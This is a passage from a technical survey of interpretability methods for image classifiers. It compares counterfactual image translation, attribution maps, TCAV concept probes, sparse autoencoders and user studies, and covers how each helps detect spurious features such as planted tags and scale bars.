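$$\text{D-IG}_k(x_R, x_C) = (x_C - x_R)_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j\big(x_R + \alpha(x_C - x_R)\big)}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

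A pixel that the translator left alone gets a score of zero because the factor in front is zero there. A pixel that changed gets a high score only if the classifier responds to it along the path. Grad-CAM and three other methods were adapted in similar ways, including DeepLift, which compares the network's internal activations on an image with those on a baseline.

They then tested each map by an intervention. They turned the map into a mask $m$ covering its highest-scoring pixels, and pasted that part of the real image into the translation:

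$$x_H = m \cdot x_R + (1 - m) \cdot x_C$$

If the mask covers what the classifier uses, the hybrid image $x_H$ should return to the original class. To reduce artifacts from the pasting, they filled small gaps in the mask and blurred its edges. Lowering the threshold enlarges the mask, so each map produces a curve of the change in the classifier's output, $f_i(x_H) - f_i(x_C)$, against the share of the image pasted back. The map's score is the area under this curve.

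Here is an example with invented numbers. The classifier gives the original class a probability of 0.95 for the real image and 0.05 for its translation. Two maps lead to these increases in probability:

| Area pasted back | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Map B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Joining the points with straight lines, the area for map A is

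$$0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.805$$

and the same calculation for map B gives 0.475. Both maps restore the original class eventually, because pasting back 100% of the image gives the real image. Map A scores higher because it finds the important part sooner.

Eckstein and colleagues used four datasets. Two were handwritten digits (MNIST) and electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A network can classify the synapses by which of six neurotransmitters (signaling chemicals) they release, but human experts can't. The other two datasets were synthetic and designed to be hard for ordinary attribution maps. In Disc-A, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is even or odd. In Disc-B, it depends on which of three shapes is missing. The table shows scores for two of the methods, with and without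 the translated image, and for two controls, a random map and the plain difference between the two images.

| Dataset | DeepLift, ordinary | DeepLift, with translation | Grad-CAM, ordinary | Grad-CAM, with translation | Plain difference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Disc-A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
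| Disc-B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Every method improved on every dataset when it used the translation. On synapses, DeepLift's score rose from barely above the random map's to nearly twice the random map's, while ordinary Grad-CAM did worse than random. On Disc-B, where the class depends on something being absent, ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.48, the same as random, but ordinary Grad-CAM did surprisingly well.

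Pasting also helps with the fourth premise, because it can separate features that change together. Someone could paste only the fovea of a diseased eye into the eye's healthy translation, leaving out the exudates. If the network then predicted disease again, the fovea would matter by itself. But pasting can't separate features in the same place, because restoring the pixels of the red circle brings back both its color and its shape.

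Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has practical limits. It needs one translator for each pair of classes, so they trained 45 for the ten digits and 15 for the six neurotransmitters. All the translators together took about 320 days of computing on a single graphics card. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need nearly half a million translators.

Their filter, which keeps only translations with a probability of at least 0.8 for the target class, may also bias the sample. Suppose a classifier recognizes some images by their texture and others by their outline, but the translator is good only at textures. The filter would discard most of the images where the outline matters, so the classifier would appear to rely on texture alone in the remaining maps.

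### Whether the score favors maps that use the translation

The score favors the new maps, at least to some extent, because pasting back a pixel that the translator didn't change has no effect. The new maps use the translation and assign zero to such pixels, but an ordinary map doesn't take the translator's changes into account. It may highlight a feature that the classifier really uses, but this won't improve its score if the translator didn't change that feature.

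The plain difference between the two images shows how large this advantage can be. It is computed without the classifier, yet it outscored every ordinary map on all four datasets and tied with the best of the new maps on digits. A map can therefore do well on this score without containing any information about the classifier.

It is fairer to compare the new maps with the plain difference, since both use the translation. On synapses, DeepLift with the translation scored 0.79 and the plain difference 0.63, so the classifier's gradients added useful information. On Disc-B, most of the new maps scored no higher than the plain difference. Multiplying each ordinary map by the size of the pixel changes before scoring it would also make the comparison fairer, because it would give the old methods the same information about location.

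Geiger and colleagues provide a check that doesn't depend on the translation. They used generated healthy versions of medical images as baselines for Integrated Gradients, then compared the resulting attribution maps with masks marking the diseased region. One of their two generators didn't use the classifier, which rules out one possible source of circularity. The table shows the share of attribution that fell outside the marked region, where lower is better. Each column except the first gives the best result of its kind.

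| Images | Black baseline | Ordinary baseline | Generated healthy baseline | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esophageal pressure | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Brain scans | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The counterfactual baselines still come out ahead, but by much less than in the 2021 results. Even the best map for chest X-rays puts 85% of its attribution outside the diseased region. The plain difference now does worse than a black baseline on all three datasets, which suggests that the pasting test was too generous to it. (The images and generators also differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.)

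Geiger and colleagues also explain mathematically why a good counterfactual should help. If $\text{CF}^*$ is a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the image only where the disease is, then for any baseline $b$

$$\|\text{IG}(x; b) - \text{IG}(x; \text{CF}^*)\|_2 \le C\,\|b - \text{CF}^*\|_2$$

where $C$ depends on the image and on how sharply the classifier responds to changes. A baseline closer to the perfect counterfactual has a smaller worst-case error. This is only an upper limit, so a distant baseline can still happen to give a good map.

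Geiger and colleagues' check has a weakness, because the masks mark the disease and the classifier may use something else. They took the map made with a black baseline, erased everything outside the mask, and replaced pixels in the order of the remaining scores. If the classifier relied on the diseased region, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. They couldn't tell whether the classifiers use information from outside the masks or whether replacing pixels makes the images so strange that the test fails.

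### Neurotransmitters in fruit flies

*Discriminative Attribution from Paired Images* (Eckstein, Bukhari and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to six datasets and reported previously unknown features of fruit fly synapses. The fullest account of those features is in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024). That study's classifier correctly identified the neurotransmitter for 87% of individual synapses. The classifier stayed accurate when the training and test synapses came from different brain regions, so it was probably not just recognizing the region.

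The researchers first tried ordinary attribution maps but couldn't interpret them, because the highlighted areas were too large and varied too much. They then translated synapses from one neurotransmitter to another and kept the translations that flipped the classifier's prediction. For each one, they used their version of DeepLift to find a small region that restored the original class when they pasted it back. By inspecting the pairs of images, they found at least one difference between every two neurotransmitters, counting only differences that appeared in both directions. For example, translating GABA synapses to acetylcholine brightened the cleft (the gap between the two cells), and the reverse translation darkened it.

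Annotators then measured 222 real synapses without knowing which neurotransmitter the classifier had predicted. Acetylcholine synapses did have brighter clefts than GABA or glutamate synapses. Glutamate synapses had larger vesicles (the sacs that hold the neurotransmitter) than GABA synapses, and darker T-bars (structures where vesicles gather) than acetylcholine synapses. Some changes in vesicle diameter were smaller than one pixel. A heatmap could highlight the vesicles but couldn't show that they were slightly larger.

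This is stronger evidence than the retinal study provides about what its network uses. Pasting shows that something in a small region affects the classifier, and the blind measurements show that people described the visible change correctly. A region can still contain several features, so brightening only the cleft would be a useful test. The vesicle statistics are also weaker than they look, because they treat the 1,153 glutamate vesicles and 1,382 GABA vesicles as independent measurements, although many came from the same synapse. The annotators checked only three of the six neurotransmitters.

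The same group developed the method into software called QuAC (quantitative attribution with counterfactuals), which Adjavon, Eckstein and others described in Funke Lab's *QuAC* in December 2024. Its tutorial, *Training from a YAML file*, uses a StarGAN, which doesn't need a separate translator for each pair of classes. According to the lab's *Example gallery*, QuAC generally made the changes the researchers expected on synthetic cells with known differences between classes, though sometimes "in surprising ways". The gallery also lists new candidate features for synapses, but the lab was still investigating how common they are.

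### What people learned from maps and counterfactuals

Clearer images are useful only if people learn more from them. Mertes and colleagues tested whether people do, using their pneumonia classifier. They compared counterfactuals, made by a translator trained to change the classifier's decision, with two kinds of attribution map. LIME divides an image into patches, fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior on variations of that image, and highlights the most important patches. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the classifier's output backwards through the network to give each pixel a share of it.

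The study analyzed data from 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person saw one type of explanation. They looked at 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had misdiagnosed, and used a slider that faded each X-ray into its counterfactual or heatmap. They then predicted the classifier's diagnosis and learned whether they were right.

People who saw counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers much more accurately. Their average was 1.47 standard deviations higher than that of the LRP group and 1.56 higher than that of the LIME group, both very large differences. (The paper also gives a test statistic of −0.92 for the comparison with LIME, which is far too small for such a difference and is probably a misprint.)

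However, the task gave the counterfactual group an easy way to find the answer. A counterfactual shows the class that the classifier didn't choose. If moving the slider makes the lungs cloudier, the classifier must have called them healthy. A participant could work this out without knowing anything about how the classifier handles new images. The maps contained no such clue because they showed only the evidence for the classifier's answer, and that evidence was in similar places for both diagnoses. A better test would let people study the explanations and then predict the classifier's diagnoses of new X-rays shown without explanations.

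Mertes and colleagues also asked participants to describe what the classifier pays attention to. They gave points for mentioning cloudy or clear lungs and partial credit for mentioning contrast. The counterfactual group scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than the LRP group and 0.66 higher than the LIME group. People who saw maps often named parts of the body, such as the abdomen, the spine or the armpits.

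This result is harder to explain by clues in the task, but the scoring assumes that the classifier uses cloudiness. The labels record cloudiness, so a translator would change it even if the classifier also relied on something near the armpits. A participant who mentioned armpits would then have been partly right but received no points. Recomputing the scores for a classifier with a known flaw, such as Olson and colleagues' agent with the hidden cannon, would avoid this problem.

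The counterfactual group was also more satisfied with its explanations than the other two groups. It trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group did. The LIME group's trust may have been misplaced, since it was much worse at predicting what the classifier would do. Mertes and colleagues think counterfactuals did so well partly because pneumonia shows up in the images as a change in texture, and they recommend testing them on other tasks.

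### Combining maps and counterfactuals

Eckstein and colleagues translate an image first, then use attribution to select the important parts of the translation. Several newer methods, including the one from Luu and colleagues, use attribution first, to decide where to edit. *MaskDiME* (2026) limits a diffusion model's changes to regions that matter to the decision and runs more than 30 times as fast as the method it builds on.

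*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* edits an image in two stages. It first changes the image's compressed code until the classifier's prediction flips or 25 steps have passed, and adds up the gradients along the way to make a mask. It then starts again and changes only the part of the code inside the mask. In a test on 100 images from a task involving zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), edits flipped the classifier's prediction on every image without the mask and on 99% with it. Using the mask lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance from 70.1 to 48.6. It also raised COUT, a score that is higher when changing a few pixels is enough to flip the class, from 0.56 to 0.81.

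The same paper tests its gradient map as an explanation by removing pixels in order of importance and measuring how quickly the classifier's output falls. On this measure, where lower is better, the gradient map scored 0.05 for the zebra task, compared with 0.08 for Grad-CAM, 0.11 for Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for LIME. On a dataset of bird species, Grad-CAM did better, scoring 41.6 to the gradient map's 48.1.

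Restricting edits to a mask prevents many irrelevant changes, such as a different sky behind the horse, but it also makes the counterfactual depend on the attribution map. If the map misses a region that the classifier uses, the edited image can't show that the classifier uses it. A small mask also doesn't separate features that share the same pixels, since the generator can still change both the color and the shape of whatever is inside.

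*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) attributes the change to named features instead of pixels. Its method, Counterfactual Attacks, resembles an adversarial attack but alters the image's compressed representation instead of its pixels, which keeps the result closer to a realistic image. With a separate set of labeled images, the method can then score how much each labeled attribute changed between the original and the counterfactual. For a face, the scores might show that the smile changed a lot and the hair color only a little.

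Such scores describe what is different about a region, which a heatmap can't do. But they measure how much an attribute changed, so a large change in an attribute the classifier ignores would still get a high score. They also cover only labeled attributes. The celebrity photographs that Goldwasser and Hooker used have labels for 40 attributes, but not hair length. If a counterfactual gives someone longer hair, anyone comparing the two pictures can see the change, but no score measures it.

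## Comparison with concept probes

Like Goldwasser and Hooker's scores, concept probes require someone to name a concept and collect examples of it first. Their advantage is that they test for the concept in the network's intermediate activations.

### Finding a concept's direction

Suppose someone wants to know whether a network has learned about stripes. They collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, run them through the network, and record the activations at one layer. They then train a linear classifier, the probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the probe works on new photographs, the layer encodes stripes in a form that can be detected with a weighted sum of its activations. The probe's weights give a direction $v$ in activation space that points from "random" towards "striped".

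Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used such directions to study a network's classes. Their method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is

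$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v$$

This is positive if nudging the activations towards "striped" raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which that happens:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ in class } k \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in class } k}$$

As a small example, take a layer with only two units, a stripe direction of $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, and four photographs of zebras:

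| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.10 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.28 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.9) | 0.30 |
| 4 | (0.1, −0.4) | −0.16 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The sizes of the sensitivities don't affect the score, so a network whose sensitivity to stripes was tiny but always positive would get the maximum score of 1.

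Training a probe on any two sets of photographs yields a direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe many times, typically 500, with different random photographs, and discard a concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5. They found with TCAV that, in standard image classifiers, red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Thirty pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that arms mattered for dumbbells.

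Concept probes have also been used to test a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The network's output for the grade "mild" was sensitive to a sign that doctors associate with a higher grade, which is consistent with its tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

TCAV has an advantage over a translator because its example images can come from anywhere. To study the classifiers of circles and squares, one could collect red squares and blue circles as examples, although neither domain contains such images.

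### Encoding a concept without using it

A network can encode a concept without using it. The classifier that uses only color probably has early layers that respond to edges and corners, so a probe for "square" could work well on those layers even though shape never affects the output. If the probe's examples were all blue squares and red circles, the probe could even succeed by detecting color, and the researcher would still label it "square".

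*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews research on how networks work internally. It warns that probes detect correlations and recommends using them only to generate hypotheses, which interventions should then confirm.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show how misleading the correlations can be. They trained a skin-cancer network on photographs that didn't contain a certain artifact, the image of a microscope lens. They then audited the network with photographs of melanomas and other lesions, after pasting the artifact into a larger share of the melanoma photographs. The network had never seen the artifact in training, so it can't have learned to rely on it. Yet as the correlation between artifact and melanoma in the audit photographs rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the artifact's share of the linear probe's total importance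 scores rose to as much as 12%. The artifact also received a substantial share when they used concept vectors.

ICON, the proposed alternative, analyzes all the named concepts together with the correct label. It divides up the variance of a layer's activations and attributes to each concept only the variance that a stronger one doesn't already explain. In the last two layers, it attributed less than 1% of the variance to the artifact. It also showed that early layers encoded the artifact both in this network and in one that had learned to use it as a shortcut, but that this encoding persisted through to the output only in the second network.

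In a network that predicts age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age itself. Follow-up tests found no significant evidence that the predictions depended on either after accounting for age.

If a network uses two correlated concepts, ICON's rule for shared variance may understate the weaker one's contribution. The method also can't identify a concept that nobody supplied. In the brain-scan network, about 22% of the variance in the predictions remained unexplained, which shows that something is missing but not what it is.

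TCAV comes closer than a plain probe to measuring whether a model uses a concept, because the gradient shows how the output responds to a change along the concept's direction. But the direction may not represent the concept it is labeled with. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect striped triangles in images where triangles came in several colors but no other shape was red. "Red" received a high TCAV score. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that it used red. They attribute the high score to overlap between the directions for "red" and "triangle".

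That is probably right, but perfect accuracy shows only that red wasn't necessary. Every red shape in those images was a triangle, so the network could have used red as extra evidence for a triangle. Testing it on a striped red square would help show whether it did.

Results also depend on the choice of layer and of random photographs. In 14% of the cases that Nicolson and colleagues checked in a network trained on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers gave a concept's influence the opposite sign from the other layers. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), using more random photographs makes the sensitivities more stable, but the TCAV score can remain unstable. The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, and a tiny change in the concept's direction can flip the sign of a sensitivity near zero.

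### Naming the concept before or after

The two approaches differ mainly in when someone has to name the concept. A probe needs the name at the start. For example, nobody would have thought to collect photographs of bright and dark foveas to probe the retinal network. Sharkey and colleagues write that probing finds only concepts "that we were already looking for". A translator needs no name, but it produces only pictures, so a viewer has to work out what changed in them.

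Naming the concept first doesn't guarantee that the name is right. A direction labeled "red" may also respond to triangles, just as someone may describe a translation as brightening the fovea when it has changed the tint of the whole retina. With a probe, however, one can at least measure how accurately the direction separates new examples of the concept from non-examples. Nicolson and colleagues did this for a melanoma classifier. The directions for clinical signs, such as irregular streaks, were only 60% to 75% accurate, while those for dark corners, dark borders and rulers were 80% to 90% accurate. A TCAV score for irregular streaks would therefore be based on a direction that represents them rather poorly.

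### Concepts that nobody named

Several methods try to remove the need for a name by finding directions automatically. One approach is to factorize the activations. Put the activations for many image regions into a matrix $A$, with one row per region, and approximate it as

$$A \approx U V$$

Each row of $V$ is a direction, and $U$ gives the strength of each direction in each region. Using only a few directions, such as ten, forces the method to find patterns that recur across many images.

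Sparse autoencoders, which supplied one of DiDAE's dictionaries, can find thousands. For an activation vector $e$, a common version computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

and trains the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$ to minimize $\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{e}$, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching entry of $z$ is a feature that is either off or on to some degree. To interpret a feature, someone looks at the images that activate it most and guesses what they have in common. So these methods leave the naming to the viewer, as translators do.

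The best recent evidence for sparse autoencoders is *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Trained on DINOv3's representations, they recovered known visual categories without labels, and matched them better than k-means and other simple methods on almost every measure. On ecological images, they picked out parts of animals' anatomy. All of these were already known, and the paper doesn't present them as new biology.

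Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained sparse autoencoders on two vision models and matched up to three features to each attribute that people had labeled in photographs of birds. Every type of autoencoder did much worse than linear probes trained on the labels. The models' representations therefore contained some information about the attributes that no small group of features captured.

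They also used an image editor to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast. If a group of features stands for "spotted breast", adding spots should activate it. In TopK autoencoders, a popular type, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to a point, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. The matches had evidently come to depend on things that only accompany the attribute. Several standard measures of quality also failed a basic check. Trained autoencoders scored about the same as untrained ones on one measure and lower on another.

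Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether features have a meaning that can be put into words. A language model received captions of image patches along with a feature's activations, proposed a concept, and used it to predict the activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations. Other measures of interpretability did not agree with this score and mostly did not agree with one another.

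The low scores aren't entirely due to the autoencoders. Captions leave out visual detail, so a feature could have a clear meaning and still score low. The check against human judgment was also small, with 16 people and two features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar problems outside vision. In synthetic data with 3,200 known features, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On language models, autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored almost as high on a standard measure of interpretability as fully trained ones (0.87 compared with 0.90).

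Automatically discovered features are a reasonable source of ideas about what a vision model has learned, but researchers need to test those ideas, just as they do with ideas from image translations.

### A user study with known answers

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic concepts with counterfactuals by asking people what they could learn from each. The study used two invented abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved in towards the middle of its body, and a Stretchy has them moved outwards. Some animals have legs in between, so their leg position doesn't reveal the class.

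The researchers then added two biases. Peekies tended to have cubic blocks and Stretchies rounded ones, but only when the legs already made the class clear. When the legs were ambiguous, and other cues were most useful to the classifier, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red. The colors were almost evenly mixed in the other cases, which made this bias harder to spot. Background color and body posture were unrelated to the class.

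The classifier was 96.7% accurate. The researchers could redraw any animal with one attribute changed, so they could measure how much the classifier relied on each attribute. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, color 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. The effect of the background had no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant.

The counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network and not from a translator. Such a network turns an image $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$ without losing any information, so one can run it backwards. A linear classifier computes the score $w^\top z + b$ from the features, and the counterfactual is

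$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The network that classifies the image also draws the counterfactual.

The study recruited 240 people and kept 192 after removing those whose written answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first group saw rows of counterfactuals. The second saw a plain grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's output from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. The third saw five concepts from a factorization of the network's activations, each shown as example images with highlighted regions. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

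| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactuals | Sorted grid | Automatic concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Animal color | Relevant | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Participants shown the automatic concepts did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. About four in five wrongly called the background relevant, and two in three wrongly called the color irrelevant. They struggled to work out what a highlighted region meant, as people do with attribution maps, so some of the failure may come from how the concepts were displayed rather than from the concepts themselves.

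Counterfactuals did slightly better than the grid overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. They helped people notice the legs and the color bias, and hurt them on the background. The background did change in the counterfactuals, though only faintly. On a scale where the legs moved by 0.662 and the color by 0.440, the background moved by 0.045. Twenty-one participants mentioned seeing this change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. (The researchers hadn't planned the comparisons for single attributes in advance, so these are a little less secure than the overall result.)

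Translators should have the same problem with the background, and it may be worse. These counterfactuals involved no separate generator, yet they still included an irrelevant change that people noticed. A translator can add changes of its own, such as swapped glasses.

The success with color may not carry over. A translator learns from the difference between all Peekies and all Stretchies. Block shape differs between them in most images, but color differs mainly in the few ambiguous ones. To match the target domain, a translator would have to change the shape often but could usually keep the color the same, even though the classifier relied more on color. Someone looking at the translations might well miss the color bias.

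The grid is worth using as a baseline because it requires only the classifier's outputs. The user studies of translators described earlier didn't include one. Olson and colleagues showed participants real game screens, but only single close matches, which don't reveal patterns across many images as a sorted grid does. Like several of those studies, the study with the grid gave people a list of attributes to judge, so it didn't test whether they could discover a feature that nobody had named.

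### Changing a named property in the image

Once a feature has a name, an image editor can often change it directly. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give an editing model a written instruction, such as one to darken a dog's fur. They then gradually raise the setting that controls how closely the result follows the instruction. This produces a series of images $I_{x_1}, \dots, I_{x_n}$ in which the property $x$ changes step by step. They run the classifier $F$ on each and compute the average size of its response:

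$$\mathbb{E}\big[|\nabla_X F|\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\nabla_x F(I_{x_i})\big|$$

Averaging the sizes of the changes in a model's output from one image to the next detects effects that reverse. Suppose someone's hair changes from brown to gray to platinum blond, and an age classifier's probability of "old" goes from 0.1 to 0.6 and back to 0.1. Comparing only the first and last images would show no effect, but the average change is 0.5. Since random fluctuation also produces changes, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times to test whether the response is systematic.

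They tested this on three classifiers of cats and dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light-furred dog in one image changed the predictions of both biased classifiers but not the ordinary one. The scores for that image were almost the same, though, at 0.0099 for the ordinary classifier and about 0.011 for the other two. Average scores for the photographs of dark-furred cats differed more clearly, at 0.0015 for the ordinary classifier and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones. An auditor should therefore use many images and check whether predictions change as well as the score.

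Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with attribution maps at predicting whether an edit would change a classifier's answer. For the classifier trained on dark cats, their score was right 84% of the time, compared with 68% for the best attribution method. This comparison favors their score because it comes from the classifier's outputs during that same edit. The score is therefore closer to a measurement than a prediction, which is fine for an audit.

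Like other generators, an image editor told to darken an animal's fur may change something else too. Penzel and Denzler report some failed edits, but point out that people can inspect the images. For skin lesions, they avoided the problem by blending real colored patches into photographs of melanomas instead of using a generative model. Some clinics' photographs contain such patches, mostly next to harmless moles. As the patches became more visible, a classifier trained on data with this bias began to call the melanomas harmless.

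### Using the methods in sequence

Penzel and Denzler call their method "non-explorative" because it needs a property to test, and they suggest combining it with exploratory methods. An image translator could be one of these. For example, Bowen and Wilson's translator added scale bars and dark corners to images of skin lesions, and Penzel and Denzler's method could now test whether the conventional network in that study uses either feature.

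Once the translations have supplied names for the concepts, researchers can collect examples of them. Nicolson and colleagues have already labeled rulers and dark corners in photographs, and found that a linear probe can recognize both fairly well from the activations of another melanoma classifier. Applying the same probes to the conventional network would show whether it encodes these concepts, and at which layers. TCAV scores, preferably from several layers, would indicate whether the concepts push its output towards melanoma.

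Changing the input is the decisive step. One could paste a scale bar onto photographs of benign lesions, make it gradually more opaque, and record the network's output at each step. Repeating this with a blank strip of the same size would show whether the network reacts to anything that covers the skin. If the probability of melanoma rises with the scale bar but not with the strip, the network uses the scale bar.

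When the edit is this easy, one can skip the probe. Probes are more useful when an edit is difficult, such as changing the tint of someone's skin without also changing the lesion. They also help decide which of many candidates to test first. A failed probe shouldn't rule a candidate out, though, because the network may encode the feature in a way a linear classifier can't detect. Translators can also miss features, so it makes sense to add candidates from a sorted grid or a sparse autoencoder.

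## Evidence on finding spurious features

Researchers often group three tasks together as detecting spurious features. The easiest is confirming a suspected shortcut, for example by pasting a scale bar onto photographs of benign lesions. It is harder to find a shortcut that researchers planted in the training data without being told what it is. The hardest task is finding a shortcut that nobody planted or suspected, because there is no known answer to check against. Most of the direct evidence on counterfactual images comes from planted shortcuts, and the researchers usually scored the results with a detector for the shortcut they had planted, which makes the task closer to confirming a suspicion.

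### A test that three other kinds of explanation failed

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed the experiments in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* around the difference between known and unknown shortcuts. They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and dog photographs. In each set, they added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a background blur) to the training images of a single class.

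To check that a classifier $f$ had learned the shortcut, they measured a spurious score. If $c(x)$ is the image $x$ with the signal added, and $j$ is the class that the signal accompanied in training, the score is

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(c(x)) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

For example, suppose a classifier assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag moves 180 of them into that group. The score is 180/200, or 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all signals and classes.

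This score is a good way to confirm a suspected shortcut, and it requires only an image editor. An explanation method therefore has to offer more, such as helping people identify which shortcuts to suspect.

The study tested attribution maps, TCAV, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. When the test images contained the tag, the attribution maps for spurious models highlighted it. For hand X-rays, these maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. Maps for normal models, which ignore the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. For the dog photographs, the range for normal models (0.73 to 0.81) fell within the range for spurious models (0.71 to 0.88). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses it.

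TCAV was less prone to such false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone supplied them as concepts, but it detected the blur poorly even when that concept was supplied.

Someone who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images to examine, and an attribution map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. TCAV didn't help here either, because its scores for the ordinary clinical concepts had similar distributions in normal and spurious models.

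Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew that there might be spurious signals. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
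|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the spurious model. The explanations made them more hesitant, but the median rating fell only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Participants who saw influence functions also gave the normal model a 3, so that explanation seems to have lowered their trust in general. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model.

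Adebayo and colleagues didn't test counterfactuals made by image translation. Translation may have an advantage here because it can add features to an image. Translating an untagged X-ray into the "pre-puberty" class could add a tag, so the viewer wouldn't need to start with a tagged image. Translation could also blur a background, although viewers might dismiss the blur as the usual softness of generated images.

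The most similar studies with altered images had mixed results. Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals helped most participants work out that an agent couldn't see its own cannon, but Singla and colleagues' annotators mostly overlooked the gender changes in counterfactuals for a biased smile detector. Sixt and colleagues' participants did well with counterfactuals, but they were judging a list of named attributes.

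### A black dot and real medical devices

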